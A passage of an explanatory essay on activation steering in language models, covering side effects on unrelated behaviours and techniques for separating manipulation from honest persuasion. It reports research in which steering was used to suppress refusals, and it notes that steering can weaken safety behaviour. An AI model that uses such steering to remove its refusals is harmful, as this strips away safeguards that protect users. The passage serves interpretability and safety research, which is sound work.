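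The size of a side effect depends mainly on the behaviour being measured. In Ong and colleagues' data, the measured behaviour alone explained 34 to 49 per cent of the variation in size, while the steered behaviour explained 5 to 15 per cent. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 53 traits in two models, suggests why some behaviours are easier to move than others. In one model, steering raised the scores for exaggeration and rudeness by about 40 points each but didn't raise the score for respect, which the model already showed by default.

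A pair such as persuasion and manipulation could have the same imbalance as the behaviours in Vennemeyer and colleagues' tests of sycophancy. If a model already argues honestly almost all the time, steering towards manipulation could seem selective only because the rate of honest argument can hardly increase. An experimenter can reduce this problem by choosing prompts on which both behaviours start near the middle of their scales.

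### Are the side effects harmful?

Side effects need not be bad, but in *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured how often steering made models worse in areas it wasn't meant to affect. They applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They tried to reduce hallucination (making things up), reduce social bias and, as a test of robustness, suppress refusals. They then scored the models on 18 datasets covering nine areas of behaviour.

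Let y_d be the model's score on dataset d before steering and y′_d its score afterwards, where 1 is the maximum. If n datasets lie outside the area being steered, the entanglement score is

Entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (y′_d − y_d)² )

Suppose steering lowers one score by 0.09, raises another by 0.03 and leaves a third unchanged. The entanglement is √((0.0081 + 0.0009) / 3), or about 0.055. Squaring removes the signs, so Siu and colleagues also separate the harmful changes from the beneficial ones:

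Entanglement² = Harm² + Benefit²

In this example, harm accounts for 0.0081 / 0.0090, or 90 per cent of the squared entanglement, although there was one change in each direction. Across all their experiments, the harmful share was 84.3 per cent. By simple count, 515 of 990 changes were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful changes were therefore somewhat more common, but the high share comes mostly from their size. (These figures leave out political views, where neither direction counts as harmful.)

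The table gives entanglement in percentage points for three of the areas, with the harmful share in brackets. Social behaviour covers sycophancy, favouring particular brands, posing as human and encouraging users to keep chatting.

| Purpose of steering | Social behaviour | Moral judgment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress refusals | 12.9 (99%) | 9.7 (92%) | 0.9 (93%) |
| Reduce hallucination | 4.2 (62%) | 6.9 (90%) | 1.1 (91%) |
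| Reduce bias | 3.7 (67%) | 3.4 (93%) | 0.8 (85%) |

The harmful share is still about 79 per cent when calculated from the published figures for hallucination and bias alone. This leaves out suppressing refusals, which produced most of the total but which a developer may rarely want to do. Even harmless-looking steering can weaken a model's safety behaviour, and Ong and colleagues found that a low cosine with the refusal direction was no guarantee against this.

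The harmful share may be high because developers have already trained these models to score well, so a disturbance has more room to make them worse than better. Comparing the results with those from random vectors of equal strength would show how much of the harm depends on the concept being steered. Siu and colleagues suggest another explanation, superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap. They present this as a hypothesis and didn't test whether closer directions produced more entanglement.

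They also steered the models towards better moral judgment. This improved Llama 3.1 8B's answers to short ethical dilemmas by up to 21.2 per cent, but two of the methods also made the model more biased. This result is hard to reconcile with a single good–bad axis, because moving along such an axis should both improve moral judgment and reduce bias.

### Predicting whether steering works at all

The studies seem to conflict on whether the separation between a concept and its contrast texts predicts how well steering changes the concept itself.

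*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), an earlier version of *What Can We Actually Steer?*, tested steering on 50 behaviours, including manipulation, in Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between positive and negative examples did not predict how strongly steering brought out a behaviour (correlation −0.045). But the gap is hard to interpret because the paper describes it in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference in trait scores.

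Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, got a very different result by taking scatter into account. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = |μ|² / (total variance of positive texts + total variance of negative texts)

where μ is the difference-in-means vector and the total variance is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in the activation. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with steerability, which they defined as how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with steering strength. The correlation was almost as high after they controlled for the dataset or the layer. A gap of a given size is less impressive when individual texts vary widely, so it makes sense that the ratio predicts better than the gap alone. The tests also differed, since Bas and Novak scored free text while Bhattarai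 and Alhanai measured preferences between two fixed answers.

Steering also depends on how consistent the examples are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering a Llama 2 chat model was more reliable when the activation differences between matched positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. If examples of manipulation range from lying to nagging, their differences may point in many directions, and a single vector for manipulation may be unreliable.

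These measures predict whether steering reaches its target, not what else it changes. Bas and Novak scored each answer for the target trait, coherence and relevance, but didn't check whether steering for manipulation altered honest persuasion. Such a check could be misleading. Steering reduced average coherence to 49 out of 100, compared with about 88 for prompting, and average relevance to 44, compared with about 80. A vector that damages text this badly would also lower a score for honest persuasion, even if the model represented the two concepts quite separately.

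### Changing the contrast

A developer might want a model to manipulate less without persuading less. None of these studies built its set of behaviours from near-synonymous moral pairs, so the evidence for any remedy comes from other traits and from the toy model.

The simplest remedy is to use persuasion texts as the contrast for manipulation. In the toy model, subtracting the resulting vector, (0, −2), from the average manipulation text gives the average persuasion text.

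The drawback is a weaker signal. If both numbers have a standard deviation of 1 in every group, each group has a total variance of 2. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 17/4 = 4.25 for manipulation against neutral text and 4/4 = 1 for manipulation against persuasion. If Bhattarai and Alhanai's result holds here too, the second vector will steer less strongly.

It may also be less accurate. In artificial data where they knew the true direction, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched that direction. They warn that other factors in the contrast data can contaminate a steering vector, and this matters more when the real difference is small. For example, if the manipulative stories involved salesmen and the persuasive ones involved doctors, much of the vector could represent occupation. Matched stories like Ruth's two dinners would reduce this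 risk.

### Making the directions perpendicular

Another option is to keep the neutral contrast but remove the manipulation vector's component along the persuasion vector. In the toy model, this leaves a vector proportional to (1, −4), with 22 per cent of the original squared length. This is the direction of the tilted probe, which steered manipulation more weakly but left the persuasion readout unchanged. Steering about two units away from manipulation along this direction moves the average manipulation text from (4, −1) to roughly (3.5, 1), close to the average persuasion text.

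Perpendicular vectors still don't guarantee independent effects. Suppose a researcher adds this vector to produce examples of manipulation for a test. A step of length 1 moves the average persuasion text from (4, 1) to about (4.24, 0.03). The persuasion readout stays at 4.12, but the text loses nearly all its honesty. The vectors for thoroughness and uncertainty were also perpendicular, but adding either one still affected the other behaviour.

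Experiments on personality showed the same limitation. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) studied steering vectors for the Big Five traits in a Llama and a Mistral model. The vectors overlapped substantially, so the researchers made them partly or fully perpendicular. Ong and colleagues note that this did not eliminate interference between the traits. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the traits occupy a slightly coupled subspace, which limits independent control of them.

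*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) describes making vectors perpendicular one after another so that developers can steer several traits at once. The order could matter a great deal for near-synonyms. In the toy model, if a developer fixed the persuasion vector and then used simple projection to make the manipulation vector perpendicular to it, the manipulation vector would lose 78 per cent of its squared length. If the order were reversed, the persuasion vector would lose that share instead.

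### Limiting collateral damage

Instead of changing the vector, a developer can look for the least damaging way to achieve a given amount of steering. This is the approach of Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*. They scale each activation h to length 1 and look for a new activation x, also of length 1, that has a chosen cosine with the target direction. Among all the possibilities, they choose the one that minimises

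(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

This is the average squared change in the activation's readouts on other directions, and Σ is a matrix that weights each direction by how much disturbing it matters. Nobody can list every direction that matters to a model, so Σ is estimated from the model's activations on reference text. Directions that the model uses often or strongly therefore get more weight.

In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, this measure of damage correlated with accuracy at below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. At equal steering success, the method gave up to 20 per cent higher accuracy than simply adding a vector. So the geometry of activations can predict some side effects if the measure covers the many directions the model uses rather than just one pair.

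Protecting general abilities might not protect persuasion, though. If little of the reference text is persuasive, disturbing persuasion will add little to the measured damage. Nguyen and colleagues let developers give extra weight to directions they care about, so a developer could protect persuasion explicitly. But if the developer put all the weight on the persuasion direction in the toy model, and we ignore the fixed length, the least damaging push would again be along (1, −4), which would protect the persuasion readout but not honesty. Developers therefore need some understanding of what separates the two concepts to choose what to protect.

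### Steering only when necessary

A developer can also leave most conversations unsteered by using conditional steering, which applies a vector only if the prompt's activations are similar enough to a chosen condition vector. Siu and colleagues found that this usually reduced entanglement without making steering less effective, compared with steering every prompt with no limit on the overall disturbance. It worked poorly for bias because the prompts about bias resembled ordinary instructions, so the condition triggered too often.

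Near-synonyms would make this problem worse. The condition would have to detect that Ruth is lying about the optician, even though she uses the same words at both dinners. If steering depended on the toy model's probe for distinguishing manipulation from neutral text, false positives could trigger the correction in almost every honest argument.
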